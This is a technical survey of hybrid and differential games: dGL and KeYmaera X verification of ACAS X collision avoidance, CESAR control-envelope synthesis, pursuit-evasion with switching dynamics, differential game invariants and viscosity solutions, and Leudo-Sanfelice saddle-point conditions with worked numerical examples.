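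Once a strategy fills in all of one player's choices, only the opponent's choices remain, and the game becomes a hybrid system. Researchers had long assumed that this system has whatever property the strategy guaranteed. Bohrer and Platzer (2020) make this precise and prove it in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*. They also add a way to state that one game refines another, meaning that any winning strategy for the first, whatever the goal, carries over to the second. A designer could then prove a result for a simple model and transfer it to a more detailed one.

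### Collision avoidance in ACAS X

KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for dGL. A user writes a proof as a script of steps called tactics, KeYmaera X applies the logical rules, and an algebra program such as Mathematica decides the remaining questions about real numbers. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Game Logic* (2018) adds symbols that can stand for any hybrid game, so a prover can store an axiom as a single formula and obtain every instance by substitution.

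*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) applies KeYmaera X to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed by the US aviation regulator. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb or descend, or not to. It must keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The advice comes from a table, and interpolating it would give at least half a trillion cases to check. Cleaveland and colleagues instead prove conditions, called safe regions, under which following an advisory avoids a collision, so an ACAS X advisory is safe if it falls within such a region.

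Suppose an aircraft and an intruder fly level at the same height, and the aircraft's pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches the advised speed after about 3.1 seconds and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6, not counting the pilot's reaction time. The advisory is safe if the intruder is still more than 500 feet away horizontally at that point.

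Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight, but the new models treat it as an opposing player. In the main vertical model, the adversary first picks any advisory from the safe region, so the proof covers all of them. The pilot then picks an acceleration, and the intruder may change its own acceleration, up to a limit c, any number of times before the pilot can respond. ACAS X does not measure the intruder's acceleration, so the pilot cannot simply react to it.

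The pilot wins by adding c to the acceleration they would otherwise use. The two aircraft then separate at least as fast as they would if the intruder did not manoeuvre, even if it climbs as hard as it can. The safe region is therefore unchanged, but the pilot's aircraft must be capable of c more acceleration.

Four of the models also limit how long an advisory lasts. In the first two, the adversary loses if it has no safe advisory left to issue, so a proof of safety can succeed even when the pilot has no safe option left. The last two prevent this by requiring that every advisory can be followed by one that is safe forever. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the pilot has a winning strategy in all seven models.

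Despite the guarantee, an intruder with greater vertical acceleration than the model allows could force a collision. One model lets the intruder vary its horizontal approach speed but not turn around and give chase, and the models with follow-up advisories do not include horizontal manoeuvres. The proofs also cover the safe regions rather than the ACAS X software itself.

### Filling in the blanks with CESAR

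Kabra and colleagues automate part of the search for invariants with an algorithm called CESAR. The user supplies the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety goal, and leaves blank the conditions for when each action is safe. CESAR fills in these conditions, which together form a control envelope, similar to the least restrictive controller.

In the CESAR example, a train at position p with speed v must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at rate a or brake at rate b, and its controller chooses between them at least every τ seconds. CESAR has to fill in three conditions: the states from which the train can stay safe, when it may accelerate, and when it may brake.

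The ideal answer to the first is a game in which Demon chooses between accelerating and braking in each round and has to keep the train short of e forever. But this formula contains a loop, so CESAR cannot work it out step by step. It replaces the game with one that is no easier for Demon, in which he may only brake. Braking over and over has the same effect as braking once for an unlimited time, so the loop disappears. The result is

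e − p > v²/(2b).

This loses nothing, since a train that cannot stop by braking continuously cannot stop at all. The train may always brake, and it may accelerate if, after τ seconds of doing so, it would still satisfy this condition:

e − p > vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second, with a = 0.5, b = 1 and τ = 2, the train can stop within 200 metres. It may accelerate only if it has more than 261.5 metres left. Between those distances it has to brake.

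When a single action is not enough, CESAR can allow up to n switches between actions. Each answer is safe, but it may leave out states from which the controller needs more than n switches. In some cases CESAR can use a companion game to show that the answer is optimal. In the two-mode example no fixed n is enough, because from x = 1.1 with T = 1 the controller has to jump every time it returns to mode A.

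A verified envelope can limit the actions of a controller that is too complicated to verify. Kabra and colleagues mention machine-learning systems that act freely within such an envelope.

### How much people have to supply

For the two-mode proof, a person had to supply the invariant J and the decision to jump. The remaining arithmetic is simple enough for a computer to do. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the ACAS X proofs took much more work.

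| Duration of an advisory | What the intruder can change | Tactic steps | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Nothing | 163 | 18 |
| Unlimited | Vertical speed | 196 | 35 |
| Unlimited | Horizontal approach speed | 242 | 35 |
| Limited | Nothing | 540 | 112 |
| Limited | Vertical speed | 724 | 319 |
| Limited, with a safe follow-up | Nothing | 3,402 | 1,786 |
| Limited, with a safe follow-up | Vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 |

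The number of steps is only a rough measure of effort, because a longer script can take less time to check. The last proof is shorter than the previous one because the team had learned from it how to organise the cases.

Cleaveland and colleagues found the pilot's strategies the hardest part to develop, and they also had to simplify much of the arithmetic by hand. Questions about real numbers are decidable in principle, but deciding them becomes slow as variables accumulate, and a game adds the intruder's variables and alternating "for every" and "there exists" conditions. The team split problems into cases, discarded irrelevant assumptions and supplied the values the strategy required. Even so, arithmetic in the algebra software took 1,163 of the 1,404 seconds for the last model, and only 247 of those seconds went to attempts that succeeded.

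A person also has to assign each choice to the right player, and KeYmaera X cannot detect a wrong assignment. If the pilot rather than the adversary chose the advisory in the ACAS X model, the proof would show only that some advisory is safe. In 2021 Cleaveland and colleagues knew of only one earlier case study that verified a hybrid game, involving a factory robot. CESAR removes much of the work for problems that fit its template, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* applies large language models to the search for proofs and controllers.

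## Differential games with changing dynamics

In basic dGL, the players act at separate moments, and the state follows fixed equations in between. But an interceptor and its target both steer continuously, and either may also change its equations of motion on the way, for instance by switching from fins to thrusters. Control theorists have worked out exactly who wins for a narrow family of such games. An extension of dGL covers far more of them, but it can be used only to prove guarantees, not to compute the best play.

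### One switch during a chase

In *A pursuit-evasion game with hybrid evader dynamics* (Shinar, Glizer and Turetsky, 2009), the evader may switch once between two possible dynamics. The pursuer knows both possibilities but not which one is active. A well-timed switch enlarges the escape zone, the set of positions from which the evader can avoid capture.

Glizer and Turetsky (2015), in *Increasing Pursuer Capturability by Using Hybrid Dynamics*, gave the switch to the pursuer, an interceptor that can steer with fins or by redirecting its thrust. Fins turn it harder but respond more slowly. Both vehicles fly at constant speed and almost head-on, so the time at which they pass each other is fixed in advance and only the sideways separation y matters. Write a_p and a_e for the sideways accelerations of pursuer and evader, A for the largest acceleration a player can command, and τ for its lag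 in responding:

y'' = a_e − a_p,  a_p' = (A_p u − a_p)/τ_p,  a_e' = (A_e d − a_e)/τ_e.

The pursuer chooses u and the evader chooses d, both between −1 and 1. The pursuer wants a small miss distance, which is |y| at the end.

The state has four dimensions, but a single number is enough to solve the game. The zero-effort miss m is the separation that would result if both players stopped steering now. With θ seconds left,

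m = y + θy' + τ_e²Ψ(θ/τ_e)a_e − τ_p²Ψ(θ/τ_p)a_p, where Ψ(s) = e⁻ˢ + s − 1.

The last two terms account for acceleration that fades gradually after the steering stops. A player steering as hard as possible changes m at the rate h(θ) = AτΨ(θ/τ). The pursuer can therefore force a hit when |m| is at most the integral of h_p − h_e over the remaining time, provided this integral is also positive for every shorter time. These positions form the capture zone. If the pursuer has both the larger A and the larger A/τ, the zone exists however much time is left. If its A is smaller but its A/τ is larger, the zone exists only near the end.

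In one numerical case, the vehicles start 40 kilometres apart and close at 5 kilometres per second, so the engagement lasts 8 seconds. The evader can accelerate at up to 50 m/s², with a lag of 0.2 seconds. The pursuer has a quick mode (48 m/s², lag 0.06 seconds) and a strong mode (55 m/s², lag 0.2 seconds). The initial zero-effort miss is 187 metres.

| Pursuer's dynamics | Largest initial miss it can always cancel | Miss distance in simulation, 95th percentile |
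|---|---|---|
| Quick mode throughout | None | 197.3 m |
| Strong mode throughout | 152 m | 35.4 m |
| Quick mode for 0.17 s, then strong mode | 192 m | 9.2 cm |

The middle column follows from the formulas of Glizer and Turetsky. The last column comes from sets of 500 simulated engagements with random wind, in which the evader turns as hard as it can one way and then reverses at a random moment.

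A mode used for a sixth of a second makes this much difference because m jumps at the switch. Position, speed and acceleration are continuous there, but the pursuer's existing acceleration then fades over 0.2 seconds instead of 0.06, so it carries the pursuer further. This shifts m by about 48 metres in the pursuer's favour. Switching in the reverse order would shift m against the pursuer. The best time to switch is a fixed interval after the start, however long the engagement lasts.

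Before the switch, the pursuer has to steer by the value m will have after the jump, so its best strategy is not simply the two single-mode strategies played in sequence. *Hybrid evasion strategy against a missile with guidance law* reports the same for a target evading a missile that changes its guidance law once. The pursuer's rule also assumes perfect information, since m includes the evader's current acceleration.

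### Switches that a player cannot foresee

*Pursuit-Evasion Guidance in a Switched System* (Turetsky and Shima, 2018) allows several switches in either player's dynamics. If both players know the whole switching schedule in advance, they can account for every future mode when computing m, so m no longer jumps and the same integral gives the capture zone.

In one example the pursuer can accelerate at up to 120 m/s² and the evader at up to 100, but after a switch the pursuer has a lag of 0.35 seconds and the evader 0.1. During the last 1.6 seconds the evader can change m faster than the pursuer can. The pursuer can bring m to zero before then, from starting values as different as 130 and −180 metres, but the evader still ends up 12.06 metres away.

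If the pursuer does not know the schedule, Turetsky and Shima assume the worst and let the evader choose it. The pursuer guesses a schedule and steers as if the guess were right. With two possible schedules, one example gives these miss distances in metres:

| | Pursuer assumes schedule 1 | Pursuer assumes schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evader picks schedule 1 | 0 | 12.75 |
| Evader picks schedule 2 | 8.71 | 3.13 |

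By assuming schedule 1, the pursuer guarantees a miss of at most 8.71 metres. The evader can guarantee a miss of at least 3.13 metres by picking schedule 2. Since these numbers differ, the table has no saddle point. A steering rule that is optimal for neither schedule might guarantee a smaller miss than 8.71 metres, but Turetsky and Shima do not consider the game in which the pursuer may use any feedback rule while the evader picks both the schedule and its own steering.

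### Two players steering inside dGL

That game is easy to write down in the extended logic. In *Differential Hybrid Games*, Platzer replaces the differential equation, one of dGL's seven constructs, with a differential game:

x' = f(x, u, d) & u ∈ U & d ∈ D.

Demon controls u, Angel controls d, and Angel decides when the flow ends. The other six constructs stay the same, so steering can alternate with jumps, tests and loops. If α and β are differential games with different equations, then in (α ∪ β)* Angel steers and also chooses every switch.

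Angel uses a nonanticipative strategy, so at each instant she knows Demon's present input. She has this advantage whether the formula is about her winning or Demon winning, so these games are determined too, even where the Isaacs condition fails.

Before the flow starts, Angel must set a limit on how long it may last, but she can stop earlier. Suppose Demon drives a car from x = −9 at a speed between 1 and 2, and the car must be strictly between −1 and 1 if Angel stops the game after more than 4 and less than 8 seconds. If she had to announce the exact stopping time in advance, he could time his arrival. Instead, she can set a limit of 7 seconds and check the car's position at 4.1 seconds. If it has not passed −1, she stops and wins. Otherwise, she wins by waiting until 7 seconds, when the car will be beyond 1.

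### Differential game invariants

To prove that Demon can keep a condition true during a differential game, one could solve the HJI equation, but Platzer gives a rule that avoids this. For a condition of the form g ≥ 0, the rule is:

if at every state x there is a u in U such that ∇g·f(x, u, d) ≥ 0 for every d in D, then g ≥ 0 → [x' = f(x, u, d) & u ∈ U & d ∈ D] g ≥ 0.

The product ∇g·f is the rate at which g changes. If Demon always has an input that stops g from falling, whatever Angel does, he can keep g at or above zero for as long as Angel chooses to continue. The condition g ≥ 0 is then a differential game invariant. When a condition combines several inequalities with "and" or "or", Demon needs a single input u that works for all of them at once.

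The rule reduces a question about two players' strategies over time to a question about real arithmetic at a single instant, which a computer can decide. It needs no grid or value function and covers every duration, whereas a numerical solution of the HJI equation usually covers a fixed horizon.

In the two-mode example, the earlier dGL proof replaced the players' inputs with worst-case rates. The extended logic can use the original equation, x' = u + d, and the rule shows directly that the controller can preserve x > 0 and x + c > 1 in mode B by choosing u = 3.

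A companion rule shows that Angel can reach a goal g ≥ 0. It requires a fixed ε > 0 such that, wherever g ≤ 0, she has an input that raises g at a rate of at least ε against every input of Demon's. If ε could vary from state to state, g could rise more and more slowly and never reach 0. In one example, Demon spins a point around the origin while Angel controls how fast it moves inward or outward. She can always pull it into the unit disc because the spinning does not change its distance from the origin.

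### An airship in the wind

*Differential Hybrid Games* applies the invariant rule to a Zeppelin that must not hit an obstacle of radius R at position o. The wind v blows steadily, the propeller adds a velocity of up to p in any direction, and turbulence adds up to r in any direction:

x' = v + pu + rd, with u and d in the unit disc.

Demon controls the propeller and Angel the turbulence. Now and then Angel may also change the wind and replace the obstacle with another, so the whole claim is

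R > 0 ∧ |x − o| ≥ R → [(v := ∗; o := ∗; R := ∗; ?C; x' = v + pu + rd & u ∈ B & d ∈ B)*] |x − o| ≥ R.

The assignment := ∗ lets Angel pick any value, B is the unit disc, and C is a condition still to be found. Angel loses if her changes violate C, so C represents the assumption that the airship detects each new obstacle in time.

The answer depends on the speeds. *Differential Hybrid Games* distinguishes three cases:

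- If r > p, the turbulence can overpower the propeller and the airship has no control.
- If p > |v| + r, the propeller beats wind and turbulence together. The distance to the obstacle is then an invariant, because the airship can always fly directly away from it.
- If r < p < |v| + r, the wind may carry the airship along, and it has to start dodging early enough.

In the last case the airship can count on a sideways speed of p − r. Moving aside by R takes R/(p − r) seconds, and in that time the wind carries it |v|R/(p − r). Let q be the point this far upwind of the obstacle's centre. Two tangents to the obstacle pass through q. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to one tangent, pointing away from the obstacle. The airship is on the safe side of that tangent if n·(x − o) ≥ R, and C means that it is on the safe side of at least one of the two tangents.

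To preserve this, the airship points its propeller along n. By the choice of q, the wind pushes it towards the tangent at exactly p − r. The propeller pushes it away at p, and turbulence can take back at most r:

n·(v + pn + rd) ≥ −(p − r) + p − r = 0.

So each side of C is an invariant, and the airship is at least R from the centre when it is on the safe side of a tangent. The proof has to treat the tangents separately because they need different propeller directions, and applying the rule to both at once would require a single u.

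With p = 0.75, r = 0.5 and a wind of speed 1, q lies four radii upwind, so an obstacle directly downwind must be at least four radii away when it appears for the airship to be safe. At three radii, turbulence can force a collision by cutting the propeller's effect to 0.25, which keeps the path within about 14.5 degrees of the wind's direction, while the obstacle blocks 19.5 degrees on either side. C is too strict behind the obstacle, because it excludes positions directly downwind, where the wind blows the airship away from danger.

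### Why the proof needs viscosity solutions

The invariant rule is less obvious than it looks, because its premise only guarantees that Demon has a good input at each state. It does not guarantee that these inputs fit together into one control over time that works against every nonanticipative strategy.

Platzer goes through the value function instead. Fix a duration T and let the payoff be g at the end, with Demon maximising and Angel minimising. The value V satisfies

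∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x).

If we replace V with g, which does not depend on time, the first term is zero and the second is at least zero by the premise, so the left side is never negative. A function with this property is called a subsolution. By a comparison theorem, a subsolution that does not exceed V at time T cannot exceed it earlier. So V ≥ g at the start. If g is positive there, V is too, so Demon can win.

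The comparison theorem is false if one ignores kinks. Suppose a player moves a point by x' = u, with u between −1 and 1, and the payoff is 0 whatever happens. The value is clearly 0. The equation is ∂V/∂t + |∂V/∂x| = 0, and V = 0 solves it, but so does

W = max(0, T − t − |x|)

wherever W is smooth. W is 0 at time T and positive earlier, which is impossible for the true value.

The definition of a viscosity solution rules out W because it also applies at kinks. At each point, the slopes of any plane that touches the graph from above must give at least zero when put into the equation, and the slopes of any plane that touches from below must give at most zero. Along the ridge of W at x = 0, one plane touching from above has slope −1 in time and 0 in x, which gives −1, so W fails. Where a function is smooth, the only touching plane is the tangent plane, and these conditions reduce to the ordinary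 equation.

The invariant can also have kinks. If the condition is that g₁ and g₂ are both positive, the proof uses the smaller of the two, which has a kink wherever they are equal. The planes that touch it from above there have slopes that are weighted averages of ∇g₁ and ∇g₂. An input u that keeps both functions from falling also works for any such average. This step uses the requirement that a single u work for both functions.

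Angel may also stop before T. Platzer models this by letting her multiply f by a factor between 0 and 1. Setting the factor to zero freezes the state, which has the same effect as stopping. The second term in the equation is then replaced by the minimum of itself and zero, and g is still a subsolution.

Goals with ≥ rather than > need another step in the proof, because a value of exactly zero does not always mean that Demon can reach zero. For example, if x' = −ux with u unlimited, he can bring x from 1 as close to 0 as he likes within a second, but never to 0. Limits on the inputs rule this out. Mitchell and colleagues published a proof of this step in 2005. Platzer found that it was circular, which they confirmed, and he supplied a new one.

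### Differential games as hybrid games

Platzer uses the same equation to prove that continuous inputs add convenience but no expressive power. For goals built only from strict inequalities or only from non-strict ones, every statement about a differential hybrid game has an equivalent in basic dGL. The translation describes the value function rather than imitating the players' steering. A continuous function is determined by its values at the rational points, and a single real number can encode all of those values. A basic dGL formula can then express that the encoded function is the viscosity solution and is positive at the current state.

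Some statements about hybrid games have no equivalent that uses only differential games, so the reverse translation is impossible. For hybrid systems, differential equations are enough to express every such statement. The translation from differential games to hybrid games is a theoretical result, and *Differential Hybrid Games* recommends proving properties of differential games directly.

### What the rules leave unproved

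The invariant rule only checks a condition. Someone must first find it, just as someone had to think of the tangents for the airship. As with loop invariants, a failed check does not show that Angel wins.

Some true invariants fail the check. If x' = −x, a positive x shrinks towards 0 but stays positive forever. The rule cannot prove this directly because it requires that x not decrease at any state. Platzer expects that a version that checks only near the boundary is possible, but such rules are easy to get wrong.

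The rule for reaching a goal is stricter than the game because it requires a single input for Angel that works against every u, although in the game she sees u first. In the earlier game x' = (u − d)², with both inputs between −1 and 1, suppose Angel wants to raise x to 0. She can always pick a d at least 1 away from Demon's u, so x rises at a rate of 1 or more and she wins. But the rule can't prove this, because Demon could match any d chosen in advance and keep x from rising.

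Both rules are used to prove who wins, so they can handle a cost only by comparing it with a threshold. A running cost becomes an extra variable that grows during play. A proof can show that Demon keeps this variable below a chosen bound, but not that the bound is the lowest possible.

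## Saddle points when flows and jumps both have a cost

Finding the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee requires the value function and a pair of strategies that achieve that cost. A hybrid game may assign costs to the time spent flowing, to each jump, and to the state in which play ends. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Hybrid Games*, by Leudo and Sanfelice, gives conditions on a single function V that cover all three costs and yield a saddle point.

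### Counting seconds and jumps

Their model has four parts. The flow set C contains the combinations of state and input under which the system may flow, and the flow map F gives the motion. The jump set D contains the combinations under which it may jump, and the jump map G gives the state x⁺ just after the jump:

x' = F(x, u, d) in C,  x⁺ = G(x, u, d) in D.

C corresponds to the invariants of a hybrid automaton, D to the guards, and G to the resets. The mode becomes one more component of x. The controller chooses u and the adversary chooses d, and either may have different inputs at jumps than during flows.

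Ordinary time is not enough to label such a play, because a ball has two velocities at the instant it hits the ground. Leudo and Sanfelice therefore use hybrid time, a pair (t, j) where t is the number of seconds of flow and j is the number of jumps. A ball that first lands after 3 seconds is falling at hybrid time (3, 0) and rising at (3, 1). A play is complete if t or j grows without limit, so a ball that bounces infinitely often in a finite time, which is an example of Zeno behaviour, has a complete play.

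The cost of a play is

J = ∑ ∫ L_C(x, u, d) dt + ∑ L_D(x, u, d) + q(x).

The first sum runs over the flows and the second over the jumps. The terminal cost q applies to the final state, or to the limit if play never ends. The controller tries to minimize J and the adversary tries to maximize it.

### Two conditions on one function

The theorem of Leudo and Sanfelice starts from a smooth function V that satisfies one condition along flows and another at jumps:

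- at every state where the system may flow, min_u max_d [L_C(x, u, d) + ∇V·F(x, u, d)] = 0;
- at every state where it may jump, min_u max_d [L_D(x, u, d) + V(G(x, u, d))] = V(x).

In both problems, the order of the minimum and the maximum must not matter, which extends the Isaacs condition to jumps. V must also agree with q at the end of every play. Then V is the value function, and the inputs that solve the two problems at each state form a saddle point. The proof compares V with the costs as they accumulate.

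1. Suppose both players use these inputs. During a flow, V falls exactly as fast as the running cost grows. At a jump, V falls by exactly the jump cost. The costs up to any moment plus the V that remains therefore always equal V at the start. At the end the remaining V is the terminal cost, so J = V(x₀).
2. Suppose only the controller deviates. Its input may no longer achieve the minimum, so V falls no faster than the costs grow, and J is at least V(x₀).
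3. Suppose only the adversary deviates. Now V falls at least as fast as the costs grow, and J is at most V(x₀).

Checking the conditions doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because each condition involves one state at a time. Step 2 relies on being able to swap the minimum and maximum. Otherwise, the adversary's input might be effective only against the controller's chosen input, and the controller could then bring the cost below V(x₀) by changing its input.

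The hard part is finding V, and no general theorem yet guarantees that such a V exists. The smoothness requirement also rules out the kinked value functions that are common in reachability problems.

Where the system may either flow or jump, V must satisfy both conditions, so the two options must be equally good. Under the inequality that Borquez and colleagues use, the controller instead takes whichever option is better. The strategies of Leudo and Sanfelice set the inputs but not the choice between flowing and jumping, so one pair of strategies can produce several plays, all with the same cost.

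### A system that may or may not jump

Leudo and Sanfelice (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Optimality and Asymptotic Stability in Two-Player Zero-Sum Hybrid Games*, work through a case with one state variable:

x' = −x + u + d,  L_C = x² + 1.304u² − 4d².

The negative weight penalizes the adversary's effort. The terminal cost is Px², where P is a number still to be found. When x reaches 1, it may jump to 0.5, at a cost of P(x² − 0.25).

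Try V = Px². The flow condition is

min_u max_d [x² + 1.304u² − 4d² + 2Px(−x + u + d)] = 0.

The best inputs are u = −Px/1.304 and d = Px/4. Substituting them and dividing by x² gives

1 − 2P − P²/1.304 + P²/4 = 0, or 0.517P² + 2P − 1 = 0,

and the positive solution is P = 0.4481. The jump condition holds too, because 0.75P + 0.25P = P, which is V(1). The value from x = 2 is 4P = 1.79.

A direct calculation gives the same result. With these inputs, x' = −1.232x and the running cost is 1.104x², so an uninterrupted flow from x = 2 has a total cost of 1.104 × 4/(2 × 1.232) = 1.79. The table compares this flow with a play that jumps.

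| Part of the play | No jump | Jump at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from 2 to 1 | 1.344 | 1.344 |
| Jump from 1 to 0.5 | none | 0.336 |
| Flow from there towards 0 | 0.448 | 0.112 |
| Total | 1.792 | 1.792 |

The totals match because the jump cost equals the drop in V. If the jump were free, the play with the jump would cost only 1.46, V = Px² would not satisfy the jump condition, and it would matter who decides whether to jump.

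The adversary adds little here, since the value from 2 would be 1.72 without it. Its influence grows as the penalty on its effort shrinks. The weight on d² is −4 in this example, and the equation for P has no real solution if that weight rises above about −0.57.

A deadline makes V depend on hybrid time. Leudo and Sanfelice, in *Sufficient Conditions for Optimality in Finite-Horizon Two-Player Zero-Sum Hybrid Games*, end the same game after 0.6 seconds or two jumps, whichever comes first. Fixing an exact number of both would exclude most plays. The flow condition gains the term ∂V/∂t, and the jump condition compares V before the jump with V at the next jump count. With V = p(t)x², the flow condition becomes

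−p' = 1 − 2p − 0.517p².

The right side of the equation for p is zero at p = 0.4481, so with that terminal weight p stays constant and the value from x = 2 is still 1.79. The jump, if it happens, comes after 0.563 seconds, just before the deadline. The terminal cost is then 0.10, compared with 0.41 without the jump. A method that tracks only the flow would omit the jump cost of 0.34.

### When a timer sets the jumps

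Many controllers act on sampled data, so their systems jump whenever a timer runs out. Let τ be a timer that rises at rate 1 and returns to 0 when it reaches T. Leudo and Sanfelice take linear dynamics and quadratic costs:

x' = Ax + B₁u + B₂d,  L_C = xᵀQx + uᵀR₁u + dᵀR₂d,
x⁺ = A_J x + B_J w,  L_D = xᵀQ_J x + wᵀR_J w.

Here w stacks both players' inputs at the jump. R₁ is positive and R₂ negative, and R_J has a positive block for the controller and a negative one for the adversary. The value function has the form V = xᵀP(τ)x, with a matrix P that depends on the timer. The flow condition then becomes a Riccati equation, the standard equation of linear-quadratic control:

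−P' = Q + PA + AᵀP − P(B₁R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀ + B₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀ)P.

The jump condition links the two ends of the interval:

P(T) = Q_J + A_JᵀP(0)A_J − A_JᵀP(0)B_J(R_J + B_JᵀP(0)B_J)⁻¹B_JᵀP(0)A_J.

To solve the pair, one can guess P(0), integrate the Riccati equation forward for T seconds, and adjust the guess until the result matches the jump condition. Setting T = 0 gives the discrete-time game, and letting T go to infinity gives the continuous-time game.

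Their numerical case has one state variable, which grows at rate 1.8 during flows if nobody steers and doubles at each jump, once a second. The weights are Q = 0.1, R₁ = 1.304 and R₂ = −4 during flows, and 1, 1.304 and −8 at jumps. All input coefficients are 1. The solution is P(0) = 6.9653, which one can check from both sides. The jump condition gives

P(1) = 1 + 4 × 6.9653/(1 + 0.642 × 6.9653) = 6.09,

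where 0.642 is 1/1.304 − 1/8. Running P' = 0.517P² − 3.6P − 0.1 forward from 6.9653 for one second also gives 6.09. From x = 2 the value is 27.9 just after a jump and 24.4 just before one.

The adversary's weight matters more at jumps than during flows. The adversary's single push at a jump changes x at once, and the gain is proportional to P(0) times the square of the push. If the weight is less than P(0), a bigger push increases the gain more than the penalty, so the maximum is infinite. The weight of 8 at jumps is just large enough. With a weight of 4, the value used during flows, P(0) would still be about 7 and there would be no saddle point.

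The terminal cost in this example is V itself, so the terminal condition holds automatically. If the controller stopped steering while the adversary kept to its linear rule, the state would grow without bound and the adversary would incur a growing penalty for its effort. The flow and jump costs alone would then fall without limit, in the controller's favour. Adding V at the current state offsets this decrease.

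Leudo and Sanfelice also allow irregular jump times, where the timer may trigger a jump at T₁ or run on to T₂. P then has to meet the jump condition at both times, so P(T₁) = P(T₂). This is a severe restriction because the Riccati equation does not depend explicitly on τ. A solution that returns to an earlier value must therefore be periodic or constant, and with one state variable it must be constant. The numerical case can satisfy P(T₁) = P(T₂) only with different weights. Raising the state weight at jumps from 1 to about 1.90 keeps P at 6.99 throughout, so the jump can come at any time.

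### A bouncing ball under attack

In the next example, the players can act only at jumps. A ball at height h with velocity v falls under gravity of 1, so h' = v and v' = −1. When it lands, both players can push it:

v⁺ = −0.8v + u + d,  L_D = Q_J v² + 10u² − 20d².

The controller wants to bring the ball to rest, and the adversary wants to keep it bouncing. Leudo and Sanfelice take V to be the ball's mechanical energy, h + v²/2. The flow condition holds because energy is constant in flight and the cost during flight is zero.

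At a landing, the best inputs are u = 0.0390v and d = −0.0195v. Since v is negative, the controller pushes down and the attacker pushes up. The ball leaves at 0.780 times its landing speed, compared with 0.8 if neither acts. The jump condition requires that the energy before landing equal the energy afterwards plus the cost of the bounce:

0.5v² = 0.305v² + 0.195v².

This fixes the weight Q_J at 0.188 (the published figure is 0.189). One can also choose the weight first. For example, if Q_J = 1, the value function is 4.68 times the energy.

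A ball that starts at height 1, moving up at speed 1, has V = 1.5. The table gives the total cost over infinitely many bounces when each player either follows the equilibrium rule or does nothing.

| | Attacker follows the rule | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller follows the rule | 1.500 | 1.447 |
| Controller does nothing | 1.646 | 1.565 |

Neither player gains if only that player leaves the top left cell. Leudo and Sanfelice found the same pattern in simulation. When they varied the strength of both rules around the optimum and plotted the cost, it formed a saddle.

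All these bounces happen within about 15 seconds, so this is a Zeno play, and the theorem still gives its exact cost. In another version, the game ends once the ball is no higher than 0.3 and no faster than 0.37. From the same start, it ends after 8 seconds, as the ball rises from the third bounce. By then the bounces have cost 1.161 and the remaining energy is 0.339, which again add up to 1.5. Because the ending depends only on the state, the players' rules don't need to track time.

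### Linear games with two modes

Leudo and Sanfelice cite earlier work on linear-quadratic differential games with two modes. That work covers switches at set times and switches that happen when the state crosses a set surface, and it also treats players who cooperate. Its conditions are necessary, so every optimal strategy satisfies them, but a strategy that satisfies them may not be optimal. The conditions on V are sufficient, so finding a V that meets them proves the result, but failing to find one does not disprove it.

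The kind of switch matters even in one dimension. Suppose we remove the jump from the scalar example and add a different mode before it, x' = x + u + d, which is unstable when u = d = 0. Both modes have the same cost weights, and switching is free and leaves x unchanged. In the second mode, V = 0.4481x², as before.

If the switch comes after exactly one second, this V is the terminal cost of the first mode. Solving the Riccati equation backward over that second gives V = 3.04x² at the start, so the value from x = 2 is 12.15.

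If instead the switch comes when x falls to 1, the players can influence when it happens. The flow condition in the first mode then gives

V = 4.318(x² − 1) + 0.448,

and the value from 2 is 13.40. V is the same on both sides of the switch, but its slope is not. At x = 1 the slope drops from 8.64 to 0.90, and the controller's push drops with it, from 3.31 to 0.34. Before the switch it pays to push hard, because reaching x = 1 puts an end to the unstable mode.

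Both cases fit the Leudo-Sanfelice conditions once the state includes the mode and, in the timed case, a clock. Each mode then has its own branch of V, which needs to be smooth only within that mode. The jump condition requires the branches to agree where the switch happens.

A switch can also affect only the cost. Gromov and Gromova, in *Differential Games with Random Duration*, consider games that end at a random time whose probability distribution follows different formulas in different periods. The expected cost weights each moment by the probability that the game is still going on, so a change of formula changes the weight while the equations of motion stay the same. They treat each period as a mode and find the optimal strategies with hybrid optimal control methods.

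## Games over the switching itself

In the linear games with two modes, a switch came at a set time or when the state reached a threshold, so the players could affect it only by steering the state. In other games, the players compete over the switch itself. They may accept a penalty to change the mode, take control of a plant from each other, or raise or lower the rate of random switches.

### Paying to switch

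In a switching game, each player has a switch with several positions, and the mode is the pair (i, j) of the controller's position i and the adversary's position j. *On the Equality of Solutions of Max-Min and Min-Max Systems* (2014) gives the example of energy production that can use oil, coal or hydroelectric power. A strategy is a sequence of switching times, with a new position for each. The controller pays c(i, k) to move from i to k, and the adversary pays e(j, l) to move from j to l. The game is zero-sum, so the controller's total cost is the running cost plus its own switching costs, minus the adversary's switching costs.

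These payments put bounds on the value function. From mode (i, j) the controller can always buy its way to (k, j), so the value cannot exceed a ceiling:

V(i, j) ≤ min_k [V(k, j) + c(i, k)].

The adversary can likewise buy its way to (i, l), which gives a floor:

V(i, j) ≥ max_l [V(i, l) − e(j, l)].

Both bounds hold at every state and time. To find V between them, let G = ∂V/∂t + L + ∇V·f, where L is the running cost and f the flow in mode (i, j). G is the rate at which the expected total rises if neither player switches. Where V lies strictly between floor and ceiling, nobody wants to switch and G = 0. If G is positive, waiting hurts the controller, which is consistent only if V is at the ceiling and the controller switches. If G is negative, V must be at the floor and the adversary switches. One equation covers all three cases:

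max { V − ceiling, min [ V − floor, −G ] } = 0.

Each mode has one such equation, and the equations have to be solved together because the floor and ceiling of one mode depend on the values of the others. Exchanging the order of the two bounds gives a second system, min { V − floor, max [ V − ceiling, −G ] } = 0. The two systems agree wherever the floor is no higher than the ceiling, but this isn't guaranteed in advance. The 2014 paper compares the two systems and relates their solutions to the upper and lower values of the game.

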